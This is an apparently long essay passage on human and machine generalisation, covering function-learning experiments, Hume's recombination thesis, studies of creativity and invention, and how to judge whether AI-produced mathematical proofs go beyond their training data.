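Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, set a harder task, in which people had to predict along a dimension in which the training examples did not vary. This is close to what Ord calls hyperpolation. Each of the 33 participants saw two bars, with lengths *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and had to set a third bar to the right length. Each relationship between the bars had 40 training examples, with feedback, and all 40 lie on a single sloping line when *x* is plotted against *y*. The test then included 36 pairs from a six-by-six grid covering the whole square of possible *x* and *y* values.

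The training examples were not enough to determine the correct answer. When the correct length was the difference between the bars, |*x* − *y*|, every training example also fitted the formula 1.41 × |*y* − 0.5|, which ignores the first bar. For two empty bars, |*x* − *y*| gives 0 and the other formula gives about 0.71.

Lucas and colleagues used five relationships, each in an original and a rotated version. Rotating the problem by a quarter circle in effect swapped the filled and empty parts of one bar. For example, "the larger of *x* and *y*" became "the larger of *x* and 1 − *y*". Distances between the points stayed the same, so a learner using only distance, or only flat surfaces, should find both versions equally hard. The table gives the average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

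| Correct length of the third bar | Original version | Rotated version |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first bar | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| Average of the two | 0.071 | 0.151 |
| Product of the two | 0.092 | 0.140 |
| Difference between them | 0.123 | 0.247 |
| Larger of the two | 0.046 | 0.130 |

For each original version, the correct formula described most participants' answers better than the alternatives Lucas and colleagues considered. Some participants could also put the formula into words, such as "the larger of the two values". For the rotated difference, people did little better than someone who set the third bar halfway every time.

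So people can predict in an unseen direction, at least when the answer is a familiar operation. The participants had presumably met averages, differences and products many times, but rarely had to compare the filled part of one bar with the empty part of another. Lucas and colleagues reproduced most of the results with a mathematical model, but they had to put the differences, products and maximums into it themselves, so the model doesn't explain where people got these ideas. The study was also small, and ten of the 32 people whose results they kept ran out of time before finishing all the relationships.

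### Curves made of parts

The model that Lucas and colleagues used is a *Gaussian process*, a way of assigning probabilities to whole curves. Its central ingredient is a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the curve's values at two points should agree. A common one is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *a* e<sup>−(*x* − *x*′)²/*b*²</sup>,

where *a* sets how much the curve varies and *b* how quickly agreement fades with distance. This kernel makes predictions from similarity, much as in Shepard's law, and they return to an average value far from the data. A different kernel can favour straight lines or repeating waves, which makes the predictions more like those of a rule. Researchers can thus describe both methods in the same mathematics and ask which kernel best fits a person's guesses.

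Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) worked backwards in this way in *The Human Kernel*. They asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth pattern and a step pattern, both difficult for standard kernels. People disagreed about the sawtooth, but one group continued it reasonably well. A Gaussian process with a flexible kernel, fitted only to the visible part of the pattern, soon drifted back to its average.

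In another experiment, 20 people continued a series of curves that all came from the same source, with the first curve repeated at the end. The second time, their guesses looked more confident and better matched the real amount of variation. They seem to have learned what the curves had in common, in addition to how each one behaved. Lake and Baroni's network did something similar when it was trained on many artificial languages before being tested on a new one.

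People also appear to have an inductive bias towards curves that combine simple patterns. Ice cream sales, for instance, might rise a little each year and go up every summer. A straight line added to a repeating wave describes both movements, and each part can be extended into next year. In 2017 Eric Schulz and colleagues reported that people who chose between possible continuations of a curve tended to prefer those built from such parts over those from a flexible kernel without them.

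A later experiment by Jagadish and colleagues tested whether people could combine the parts themselves. As Thalmann and Schulz describe it, participants learned which keys earned the most reward when the rewards followed a straight line, and separately when they followed a wave. When the rewards then followed the sum of the two, which participants had not practised, they chose very well on the first trial, showing compositional generalisation with curves as the parts instead of words.

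### The case that brains interpolate

Some neuroscientists think experiments like these give a misleading picture of everyday human abilities. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, make perhaps the strongest scientific case that brains mostly interpolate. They estimate that the brain has more than 100 trillion adjustable connections, so it could fit an enormous number of experiences directly, without first finding a short rule that explains them. They compare this to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without understanding the problem.

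This kind of fitting needs plenty of data. If the known points are close together, even a simple average of the nearest ones will be accurate. Hasson and colleagues argue that ordinary life provides this dense coverage. People see familiar objects from thousands of angles, and children hear millions of words a year. If nearly everything that happens to someone is similar to something that has happened to them before, being unable to extrapolate will rarely matter.

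They illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 adjustable weights, trained on 10,000 points from a wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly and failed outside it. They then trained the same network on points from −15 to 15. Over this wider range the curve wandered irregularly and no simple formula described it, but the network fitted it too. Someone who correctly identified the wave in the middle and extended it in both directions would have been wrong outside that range.

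Generalisation requires more than capacity and data. Hasson and colleagues list five requirements: a world with stable structure, broad and dense experience of it, a system with enough dimensions to represent it, a useful goal for learning, and some restraint on wild solutions. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels could memorise them but not generalise from them, because random labels have no structure to find.

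Face recognition is the best human example offered by those who think people interpolate. People know roughly 5,000 faces, and they are often worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have rarely met. We would expect this if they interpolate among faces they have seen, but it is harder to explain if they have learned a general formula for faces. Still, similar errors don't prove that brains and networks use the same method. Bowers and co-authors (2022) argue that networks can predict human responses to pictures well while having little in common with biological vision.

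The function-learning results support part of the argument. The students in DeLosh's study did very well inside the practised range and much worse outside it, and two of them didn't extrapolate at all. EXAM, the model that described the group best, relies heavily on stored examples.

Other parts of those results fit poorly. DeLosh and colleagues had students practise on 8, 20 or 50 different doses, always over 200 trials. The number of doses made no reliable difference to training or to later predictions, so eight examples were dense enough. Most students also continued the curve well beyond their data, unlike the network with the wave. In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, the training examples had no density in the new direction, and people still found the larger of two bars quite accurately.

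A defender of direct fit can answer that the training examples were only a tiny part of the participants' experience. Straight-line relationships are common in daily life, and everybody has compared two lengths. The participants also did badly on most of the rotated problems, as we would expect if they depended on familiar operations. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what interpolation means. For most points on the grid, the participants had no nearby example to average. They applied an operation they knew to bars for which nobody had demonstrated it. To call that interpolation, we would have to describe a space whose points are operations such as "take the larger" and say what lies between them, which Hasson and colleagues don't do.

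They also don't claim that people only interpolate. They write that human thought "at its best" looks for the global rules needed to extrapolate to new kinds of situation. In their view, direct fitting explains fast, automatic abilities such as seeing and recognising faces, and slower reasoning grows out of it, though they leave open how. In the experiments on curves and bars, participants had time to think and could sometimes state the rule. Those experiments therefore mostly concern slower reasoning and are weak evidence about how people recognise faces.

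### Where people fail

People don't always generalise well, even when they have time to think. Thalmann and Schulz gather evidence of systematic failures, many of which come from a preference for simplicity. People learn straight lines faster than curves, and often treat a curve as if it were straight. In a 2015 study by Donkin and colleagues, about a third of participants sorted objects by a simple rule that clearly suited the categories badly. People also find it hard to shift their attention from a feature that used to matter to one that matters now.

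Practice on one task often helps surprisingly little with another. People who train on a working memory task, which involves holding information in mind while using it, can improve a great deal without getting better at very similar memory tasks. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) traces such results back more than a century. Robert Woodworth and Edward Thorndike gave people extensive practice at judging the areas of rectangles, and found that these people got no better at judging the areas of other shapes.

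In a famous later experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution, like the general's, is to split the force, by aiming weak rays from several directions. Many people missed the connection unless the experimenter hinted that the story might help. Dekker and colleagues say that such hints are a recurring difficulty in the research, because they can make it look as if people transfer ideas on their own. People often transfer a solution when two problems look alike, but often fail to when the problems share only a deeper structure.

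Thalmann and Schulz suggest that generalisation depends on two overlapping stages. People first decide which features of a task matter, partly from background knowledge, and a wrong guess can mislead them for a long time. With practice, they then form more precise or more abstract representations of those features. On this account, a skill transfers if the same representations are useful in the new task. Learning to read music for the flute helps someone play the piano, whereas practice at remembering numbers may not help them remember pictures. The account fits the mixed results well, but to predict transfer, researchers would need to know which representations a person has formed.

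Dekker and colleagues found that the choice of examples can also make a large difference to whether people generalise. In their experiment, people learned where to move a cartoon pirate in response to a coloured shape. In one version, the colour gave the position along one axis and the shape gave the position along the other. People trained on nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. Among those who learned the training examples well enough, about three in four generalised when the examples varied one feature at a time, compared with 21 of 61 when colour and shape changed together. In a second experiment, the examples always varied one feature at a time, but some people saw them sorted by feature and others in random order. In this version of the task, 47 of 58 people generalised after the sorted examples and 36 of 60 after the randomly ordered ones.

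## Judging whether a new human idea is a recombination

In the experiments on curves and bars, people did best when they could apply an operation they already knew to material they had not seen. Some people think that all human originality works like this, including the greatest discoveries in science. Their argument goes roughly:

1. All the materials of thought come from experience.
2. The imagination can only join these materials, rearrange them, enlarge them or reduce them.
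3. So every new idea is a recombination of things its author had already met.

Both premises are in Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He holds that the mind's creative power amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience provide, though he admits that thought seems free to go anywhere. Someone who imagines a golden mountain has only joined the ideas of gold and a mountain. In Hume's view, we form even the idea of God by noticing goodness and wisdom in our own minds and increasing them without limit.

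Hume gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that whenever we take an idea apart, we find copies of earlier *impressions*, his word for direct sensations and feelings. He challenges anyone who disagrees to produce an idea without such a source. The second is that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it, so a blind man "can form no notion of colours".

The claim about blindness can be tested, and it looks at best half right. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that people blind from birth often didn't know the usual colours of particular objects, but reasoned about colour much as sighted people do. Both groups thought two samples of an unfamiliar gem were more likely to share a colour than two copies of a manufactured object whose colour made no difference to its use. The blind participants presumably learned some of this from conversation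 and worked out the rest. Conversation is still experience, but if experience includes everything a person has heard others say, the first premise rules out very little.

### The missing shade of blue

Hume gives an exception. A man has seen every shade of blue but one. Somebody lays the shades out in order from darkest to lightest, and the man notices a bigger jump where the missing one should be. Hume thinks few people will doubt that the man can imagine the missing shade. He then dismisses the case as too "singular" to be worth changing the principle for.

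The missing shade of blue isn't a very singular case, since the same thing should work for a missing musical note or a missing strength of coffee. Hume can't say that the man blends the two neighbouring shades, because he has argued that each shade is a simple idea, independent of the others, with no parts to blend. He could have added a fifth operation, filling a gap in a series. This is interpolation in the loose sense, and it gives the man an idea that is new to him but not surprising.

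A colour outside the series is much harder to imagine. Many birds see ultraviolet light, and nobody knows how to picture what it looks like to them, which fits Hume's remark that other beings may have senses we cannot conceive of. But people have a concept of ultraviolet. In 1801 the physicist Johann Ritter noticed that silver chloride darkened beyond the violet end of the spectrum, where he could see no light, and concluded that something was there. Hume's principle is more convincing for mental pictures than for concepts, and most of the ideas people argue about in science are concepts.

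### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published a study of how far people depart from what they know when they try to invent something. He asked college students to imagine, draw and describe animals from a planet elsewhere in the galaxy. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work* recounts that most of the creatures had the typical features of animals on Earth: sense organs, limbs, and matching left and right sides. The students also carried over features that go together. Those told that the animal had feathers were more likely to give it wings and a beak than those told that it had fur.

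In a later repeat with 71 students, 99 per cent of the creatures had at least one familiar sense organ, 97 per cent had a familiar kind of limb and 91 per cent were symmetrical. About two thirds of the students said that Earth animals had influenced them. Judges rated originality from 1 to 7, and students who named particular animals averaged 3.2, while the others averaged 4.3.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why the students' creatures resembled Earth animals. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) asked one group to imagine creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as they could. These people varied the number of eyes and limbs more than a control group did, but kept symmetry, standard senses and standard limbs just as often. A third group could describe anything that might live on another planet, and didn't have to draw it or think of it as an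 animal. Of this group, 75 per cent still produced creatures with standard senses and limbs.

Some of the drawings are literal recombinations. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, collected 25 from students in Japan. Eyes appeared in 88 per cent of the drawings and legs in 72 per cent. One student drew a lizard with leaves for ears, so that it could live by photosynthesis. Another drew a living parasol that generated energy like a wind turbine.

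These studies are good evidence that people start from familiar examples, but weaker evidence that they can't do anything else. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that such tasks themselves bring familiar examples to mind, and uses abstract shapes instead. A student who hears "animal" has reason to draw something others would recognise as one. Eyes and legs are also useful to a creature that has to find food, so a biologist who had thought hard about the problem might well include them.

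*A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* proposes a theory of how people invent new members of a category, in terms close to those of machine learning. People's knowledge of the category is a probability distribution over its possible members, and they invent a new one by sampling from it. If this is right, an invented animal is in-distribution by definition, however odd it looks.

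### Counting combinations in papers and patents

Students with a few minutes and a pencil may not tell us much about scientists. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at 17.9 million research papers and recorded which journals each paper cited together. They then shuffled the citations at random many times, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, and gave every pair of journals a score:

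*z* = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling.

A positive score marks a conventional pair and a negative score an unusual one. In 1980, *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55, while *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67. For each paper, Uzzi and colleagues calculated the median and the 10th percentile of its pairs' scores. If the 10th percentile was below zero, they counted the paper as having some unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years.

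| Hits per 100 papers, 1990–2000 | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Middle score in the upper half of all papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Middle score in the lower half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers thus combine a few odd pairings with many very conventional ones. The study couldn't have produced evidence against the recombination thesis, though people often cite it as support. Its method counts any paper that cites two journals as a combination, whatever the paper contains. Uzzi and colleagues found out which combinations other scientists go on to cite.

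It is unclear whether the score identifies novelty. Fontana, Iori and colleagues, in *New and atypical combinations*, tested such measures on 230,854 physics articles, using work connected with Nobel Prizes as a check. The score for unusual pairs overlapped with existing measures of how interdisciplinary a paper is. A rival measure, based on pairs that have never occurred before, did not reliably distinguish novel articles from the rest. Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues wrote in their own follow-up, *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge* (2015), that research on how to identify effective recombinations was still at an early stage.

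Patents offer a fairer test, because the records can show a new part as well as a new combination. The US Patent Office labels whatever is new about each invention with one or more codes from a list of about 161,000. One code, for example, covers using superconductors above a certain temperature to measure or test things. If no code fits, the examiners can add one. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) found in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* that 77 per cent of patents from 1790 to 2010 had at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by the end of the period.

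Throughout those two centuries, about 60 per cent of new patents combined codes in a way that no earlier patent had. But new codes became rare after about 1870, and by the late nineteenth century inventors had already used some 150,000. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention since then has consisted almost entirely of combining existing technologies.

That result is striking, since the period includes the transistor, the laser and genetic engineering. But the codes are broad, and when the office adds one, it relabels every earlier patent that fits. Later examiners therefore drew up the list of parts available in 1900. The patent for recombinant DNA, one of the founding inventions of biotechnology, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class. It is hard to tell from those codes what its inventors had thought of.

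The other 40 per cent of patents are also a problem for the thesis. By law, each had to contain something new, yet each reused a combination of codes already on record. Their novelty must lie at a finer level of detail than the codes record. It may be a recombination of smaller parts, but the patent records can't show this.

### When several people have the same idea

People who think that new ideas are made from available parts often point to *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people reach the same result independently, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. If the parts are available and many people are working on the same problem, we should expect some of them to combine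 the parts in the same way.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared Merton's figures with what would happen if a thousand blindfolded men each reached for one of a thousand apples. By chance, about 184 apples would have two hands on them, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. These numbers fall off at about the same rate as Merton's. Another 368 apples would have no hand on them, so if Price's comparison is right, many ideas stay within reach for a long time without anybody finding them.

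When several people make the same discovery independently, they haven't necessarily recombined the same ideas. At least four people observed sunspots through telescopes in about 1610 and 1611, soon after the telescope's invention, because they were all looking at the same sun with the same new instrument. Multiple discovery shows that a discovery doesn't depend on one particular person. It doesn't show whether people made it by recombining ideas, by making new observations, or through an ability to form new concepts that many people share.

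### How small the parts are

Every book in English rearranges the same 26 letters. At the level of letters, the thesis that new ideas are recombinations is therefore true of *On the Origin of Species*, but it is equally true of random typing, so it can't explain the difference between them. There are about 10<sup>707</sup> possible sequences of 500 letters, and knowing the alphabet doesn't help a writer choose a good one.

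This problem remains when the parts are larger. An inventor who wants to combine three of the patent codes can choose them in about 700 trillion ways, nearly all of them useless. Even if an invention combines three known things, we would mostly like to understand how somebody came to try those three. The recombination thesis alone doesn't explain this, but a theory that treats discovery as many variations followed by selection is an attempt to do so.

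A loose list of operations causes the same problem as small parts. If "altering" is allowed, someone defending the claim that new ideas are recombinations can turn any old idea into any new one by altering it enough. Hume's challenge to produce an idea that doesn't come from experience is harder to meet than it looks, because he allows himself to enlarge and reduce things without limit.

At the other extreme, if the parts have to be whole theories, the thesis is false, since few new theories are just two old ones put together. Some replace an old theory instead, as Antoine Lavoisier's account of burning did away with phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release. The thesis is only interesting for parts of intermediate size, such as facts, methods or concepts.

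### How children get the idea of seven

If the parts are concepts, the thesis faces a difficulty that Hume didn't discuss, because some concepts don't seem to be combinations of earlier ones. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that whole numbers are an example. She bases her argument on how children learn to count.

Infants can keep track of up to three or four separate objects, and they can roughly compare larger collections, telling 8 dots from 16 but not from 9. Neither ability gives them the idea of exactly seven. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but if an adult asks for three toy fish, they grab a handful. Children first learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three". At around three and a half or four, they quite suddenly become able to count out any number within the list they know.

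On Carey's account, the child first learns the number words as a list of meaningless sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miny, mo". The child then matches the first few words to small groups of objects, notices that the next word in the list goes with one more object, and assumes that this holds for the rest of the list. The new system can express "exactly seven", which neither of the infant's systems could. Carey calls this process *bootstrapping*.

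Jerry Fodor, who had used systematicity to argue against neural networks, thought that learning of this sort was impossible. He argued that to learn what "seven" means, a child has to guess a meaning and check the guess against what people say. But to guess that "seven" means *exactly seven*, the child must already be able to think *exactly seven*, and so learns only a word for a concept they already had. He concluded that learning can't let anyone think what they couldn't think before.

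Carey can reply that the child never frames that guess, because the words come first and get their meaning from their places in the list. But it's then unclear why the child extends the list correctly. Lance Rips and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the evidence also fits a system in which the numbers go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock. This is the problem of "grue" again, and the child must have some inductive bias that rules the circle out. The sudden change may also be less of an insight than Carey thought. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found that many children who could count out objects correctly still didn't know that adding one to a box of five makes six.

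If nobody can learn a basic concept, as Fodor argued, basic concepts must be innate, and Fodor was at one time willing to say this even of *carburettor*. That would preserve the second premise of the recombination argument, because every later thought could be built from the original stock, but it would contradict the first, because the stock would no longer come from experience. Carey's account stays closer to Hume, since the child combines familiar things, the count list and small groups of objects. But the child gains a way of thinking that none of these ingredients provided, so a defender of the argument who calls this "recombination" should admit that recombination can increase what a person is able to think.

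### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, separated three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a collage or a poetic image. *Exploratory* creativity finds things nobody had noticed within a *conceptual space*, a style of thinking with its own rules, such as the sonnet or chess. *Transformational* creativity changes one of those rules, so people can have ideas that the old rules didn't allow.

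Non-Euclidean geometry is a clear example of a transformation. Euclid assumed, in effect, that through any point not on a straight line there is exactly one parallel to that line. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently assumed instead that there is more than one parallel, and found a consistent geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

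In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) use Boden's terms to argue that human achievements don't come from mechanically recombining earlier ones, and that people make new paths by understanding the old. Boden's distinction gives them some support, because exploring a space requires understanding its rules, while sticking pictures together may not. But it doesn't refute the thesis that new ideas are recombinations. Denying a known assumption is a very simple operation, and a defender can say that Bolyai and Lobachevsky combined "not" with one of Euclid's postulates.

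The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins made a related point about Boden's theory in 2006. In a larger space whose points are sets of rules, changing a rule is a move from one point to another, so transformation becomes exploration one level up. This is correct, but somebody has to think of the larger space. Mathematicians before 1800 understood negation as well as Bolyai did, but most of them were trying to prove the parallel postulate, so they weren't looking for a geometry without it. Boden's three kinds of creativity are therefore more useful for describing what an idea does to a field than for finding where its ingredients came from.

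### What Darwin and Wallace already had

Natural selection is a good test case because two people reached it independently and one of them left detailed notebooks. Charles Darwin worked out the main idea in 1838 but hadn't published it by 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace thought of it during a fever in what is now Indonesia and sent Darwin an essay about it. Friends arranged a joint reading of their work in London that July. The theory is that individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and more are born than can survive, so useful differences spread and add up, eventually producing new species.

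Nearly every ingredient was old:

- Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and Darwin's own grandfather had argued that species change. Wallace took up the idea from *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous bestseller of 1844.
- Farmers and pigeon fanciers knew that animals vary, that young resemble their parents, and that a breeder can change a breed by choosing which animals to mate.
- Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population, if unchecked, outruns the food supply. Both men credited him with starting the decisive train of thought.
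- Charles Lyell's geology provided the enormous stretches of time.
- Each man had seen on his travels how similar but distinct species live on neighbouring islands.

Even the idea that nature removes unfit individuals was familiar. The naturalist Edward Blyth described it in 1835, but he thought it kept species the same by removing individuals that departed from the type. Malthus had also discussed breeding, but he argued against the conclusion Darwin later drew from it. He wrote that however long breeders selected sheep for small heads and legs, these would never get as small as a rat's.

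At a minimum, Darwin and Wallace connected these facts and concluded that the process Blyth thought would preserve species could create new ones, and that the limits Malthus saw in breeding didn't apply. Whether this addition counts as a recombination depends on how small the parts being recombined can be.

| What counts as a part | What the two men already had | What was new | Is it a recombination? |
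|---|---|---|---|
| A word | All the words they needed | The order of the words | Yes, trivially |
| A fact or observation | Variation, inheritance, overpopulation, long ages | The causal link between them | Yes, and informatively |
| An explanation | Blyth's weeding out, which keeps species fixed | The opposite conclusion | Only if reversing a part is allowed |
| A way of thinking about species | Fixed types, with individuals as imperfect copies | Varying populations with no fixed type | Probably not |

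The biologist Ernst Mayr argued for the view in the last row. He called the change *population thinking*, and held that Darwin treated individual differences as what mattered, where earlier naturalists had treated them as noise. A defender of the recombination view can answer that breeders already thought of their flocks this way, and that Darwin applied the same thinking to wild animals. That answer is reasonable, but it divides "a way of thinking" into smaller parts after the fact.

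Wallace's example makes the list of ingredients for natural selection less certain. Darwin opened the *Origin* with selective breeding and based his case on a comparison with it. Wallace rejected that comparison in his 1858 essay, arguing that farm animals depend on human protection and that we can learn little about wild animals from them. So one of the two discoverers reached the idea without an ingredient that many accounts treat as essential. Either breeding was never necessary, or two different sets of ingredients can produce the same idea.

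Having the parts was not enough to produce the theory either. Thousands of educated people had read Malthus and knew something about breeding. After learning of the theory, the biologist Thomas Huxley said he had been extremely stupid not to think of it himself. Darwin had spent more than a year filling notebooks with questions about how species change before he read Malthus, so he knew what a missing piece would have to do. A list of the parts leaves out that question, which he needed to recognise the answer.

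### Making the thesis testable

To test whether a person's new idea is a recombination, a researcher has to list the possible parts before looking at the idea, using evidence of what the person knew. Darwin's notebooks and reading lists make this feasible in his case. Most people leave no such record, which is one reason to run experiments with abstract shapes or invented words, where the researcher supplies at least some of the material.

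The tester should also decide at the start which operations count as recombination, and apply the same list to every case. Allowing only joining and rearranging is a real restriction, and a wider list might add reversing, enlarging or filling a gap. Hume's missing shade counts as a recombination under the wider list but not under the narrow one. Either result is informative if the tester chose the list beforehand.

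Some possible result must also count against the thesis. The patent records come close to meeting this condition, since a large number of new codes after 1870 would have counted against it. Measures of scientific novelty can provide a similar test. A survey by Shibayama (2026) separates indicators of new combinations of phrases from indicators of phrases nobody had used before. If important papers in a field mostly introduced new phrases, that would be evidence against a strong form of the thesis. However, a new phrase can be a new name for an old thing, and Shibayama warns that researchers have done little to validate any of these indicators.

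Another test uses dates, because a recombination can't be older than its parts. Anyone who says that Malthus supplied the last piece of natural selection has to predict that nobody had the idea before 1798. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote in the first century BC that the young Earth produced many strange creatures, and that those unable to feed themselves or breed died out. This probably isn't natural selection, since Lucretius didn't have the idea of small inherited differences adding up to new species. If it is, the prediction fails by more than 1,800 years. Anyone who rules out Lucretius on these grounds needs an exact description of the new idea as well as of its parts, and has to write it down before anybody looks for precursors.

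## Judging whether a machine has gone beyond its training data

Nobody can list everything Darwin had read or heard, but a language model learns from a finite collection of files, which someone could in principle search for any idea the model produces. Companies rarely let outsiders do this, and an idea is much harder to search for than a sentence because it may appear in other words or in another branch of the subject.

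To count as going beyond its training data, a model's output has to be good as well as new, since a random string of letters is almost certainly absent from the data too. Even then, the model may not deserve the credit, because a person may have put the decisive idea in the prompt or picked the one good answer out of thousands.

### Ruling out copies, errors and help

These checks are easiest in mathematics, where people publish lists of unsolved problems and mostly agree on what counts as a proof. Even there, "unsolved" can mean only that the person keeping the list hasn't heard of a solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced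 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, which was useful but not new mathematics.

One test uses problems whose answers nobody knows but a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, collects such problems. One is to find a square grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A model can't have copied such a grid if nobody has ever found one. But it could still have read about the method for finding it, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model came up with the method itself.

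Mathematicians increasingly check proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files, listing the axioms behind the main theorems, and running everything through Lean's core checker, then a second, independently written checker. These checks found no errors. As Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In this case, reviewers matched it against a statement that Lean's users had already vetted, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

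The amount of human help varies widely between results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that most of these came from a single prompt, whereas the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes drily that a link to the problem should be enough.

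It is harder to see how results were selected than how the model was guided. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton objects that the company hadn't said how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. Without knowing about the failures, it is hard to say how reliably the model can produce another new proof, though they don't make the successful proofs any less new.

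### Variation and selection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argued in 2026 that models trained only by imitation can't produce work that is both new and good. He says that when such a model's output is good, this is usually because it resembles good material in the training data, and that when the output departs from that material, the model has no way to evaluate whether the departure is an improvement (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*).

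According to Sutton, discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them and keeping the ones that work. A model that only imitates can produce options, but a good option is lost if nobody recognises its value.

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed much the same theory in 1960, in a paper on "blind variation and selective retention" in creative thought. He held that evolution, trial-and-error learning and scientific thinking all work this way. By "blind" he meant that whoever produces the variations doesn't know beforehand which will succeed, not that every variation is equally likely. Existing knowledge can guide a search over familiar ground, but beyond that people have to try things without knowing whether they will work.

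Many of the trials happen in the head. Someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door can imagine turning it on its side before lifting anything. Campbell thought people had learned to run such mental trials through earlier trials in the world. A common objection is that experts' guesses aren't blind, since a chess master considers only a few moves and most of them are good. Campbell's theory can explain this by the master's earlier trials, but then blindness becomes a matter of degree.

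Ord's account of evolution fits this theory. He asks how evolution could get from single cells to eyes and wings, which lie far outside anything that existed three billion years ago. His answer is that mutations can change any letter of an organism's DNA, and so can in theory lead to any other sequence, and that the environment tests each result. A language model has something like the DNA, because every proof is a string of symbols that it could write down, including proofs that nobody has thought of. But if it learned only by imitation, it lacks anything like the environment's test.

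Campbell was writing about people, so his argument doesn't distinguish people from machines. A scientist who never checked their ideas would have the same problem.

### What a checker adds

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at a hard problem succeeds. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 99.3 per cent. But somebody has to find the success among the failures. If a checker accepts every correct attempt and also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

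0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the checker accepts only one wrong attempt in a million, the share of accepted attempts that are correct rises to 99.9 per cent. This helps explain why machines have progressed so quickly in games, programming and mathematics, where checking takes little effort and is nearly perfect.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. It estimated the chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game at about 1 in 10,000, but played the move anyway because its search rated the move as likely to win. Sutton accepts AlphaGo, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as cases of true discovery. His criticism applies to models that don't evaluate their output while they work.

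Few of the leading models of late 2026 fit that description. Companies train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models can test their ideas as they work. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how such systems propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims and try to prove each one, with many attempts running at once. Some agents supervise others and abandon approaches that aren't working. These systems therefore vary, evaluate and retain ideas, at least for the length of the job.

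Even a machine trained only to imitate people can outperform them, though the improvement may be too modest in kind to count as a discovery. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to imitate chess players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different weak players make different mistakes, so a network that favours their most common move avoids many of those mistakes.

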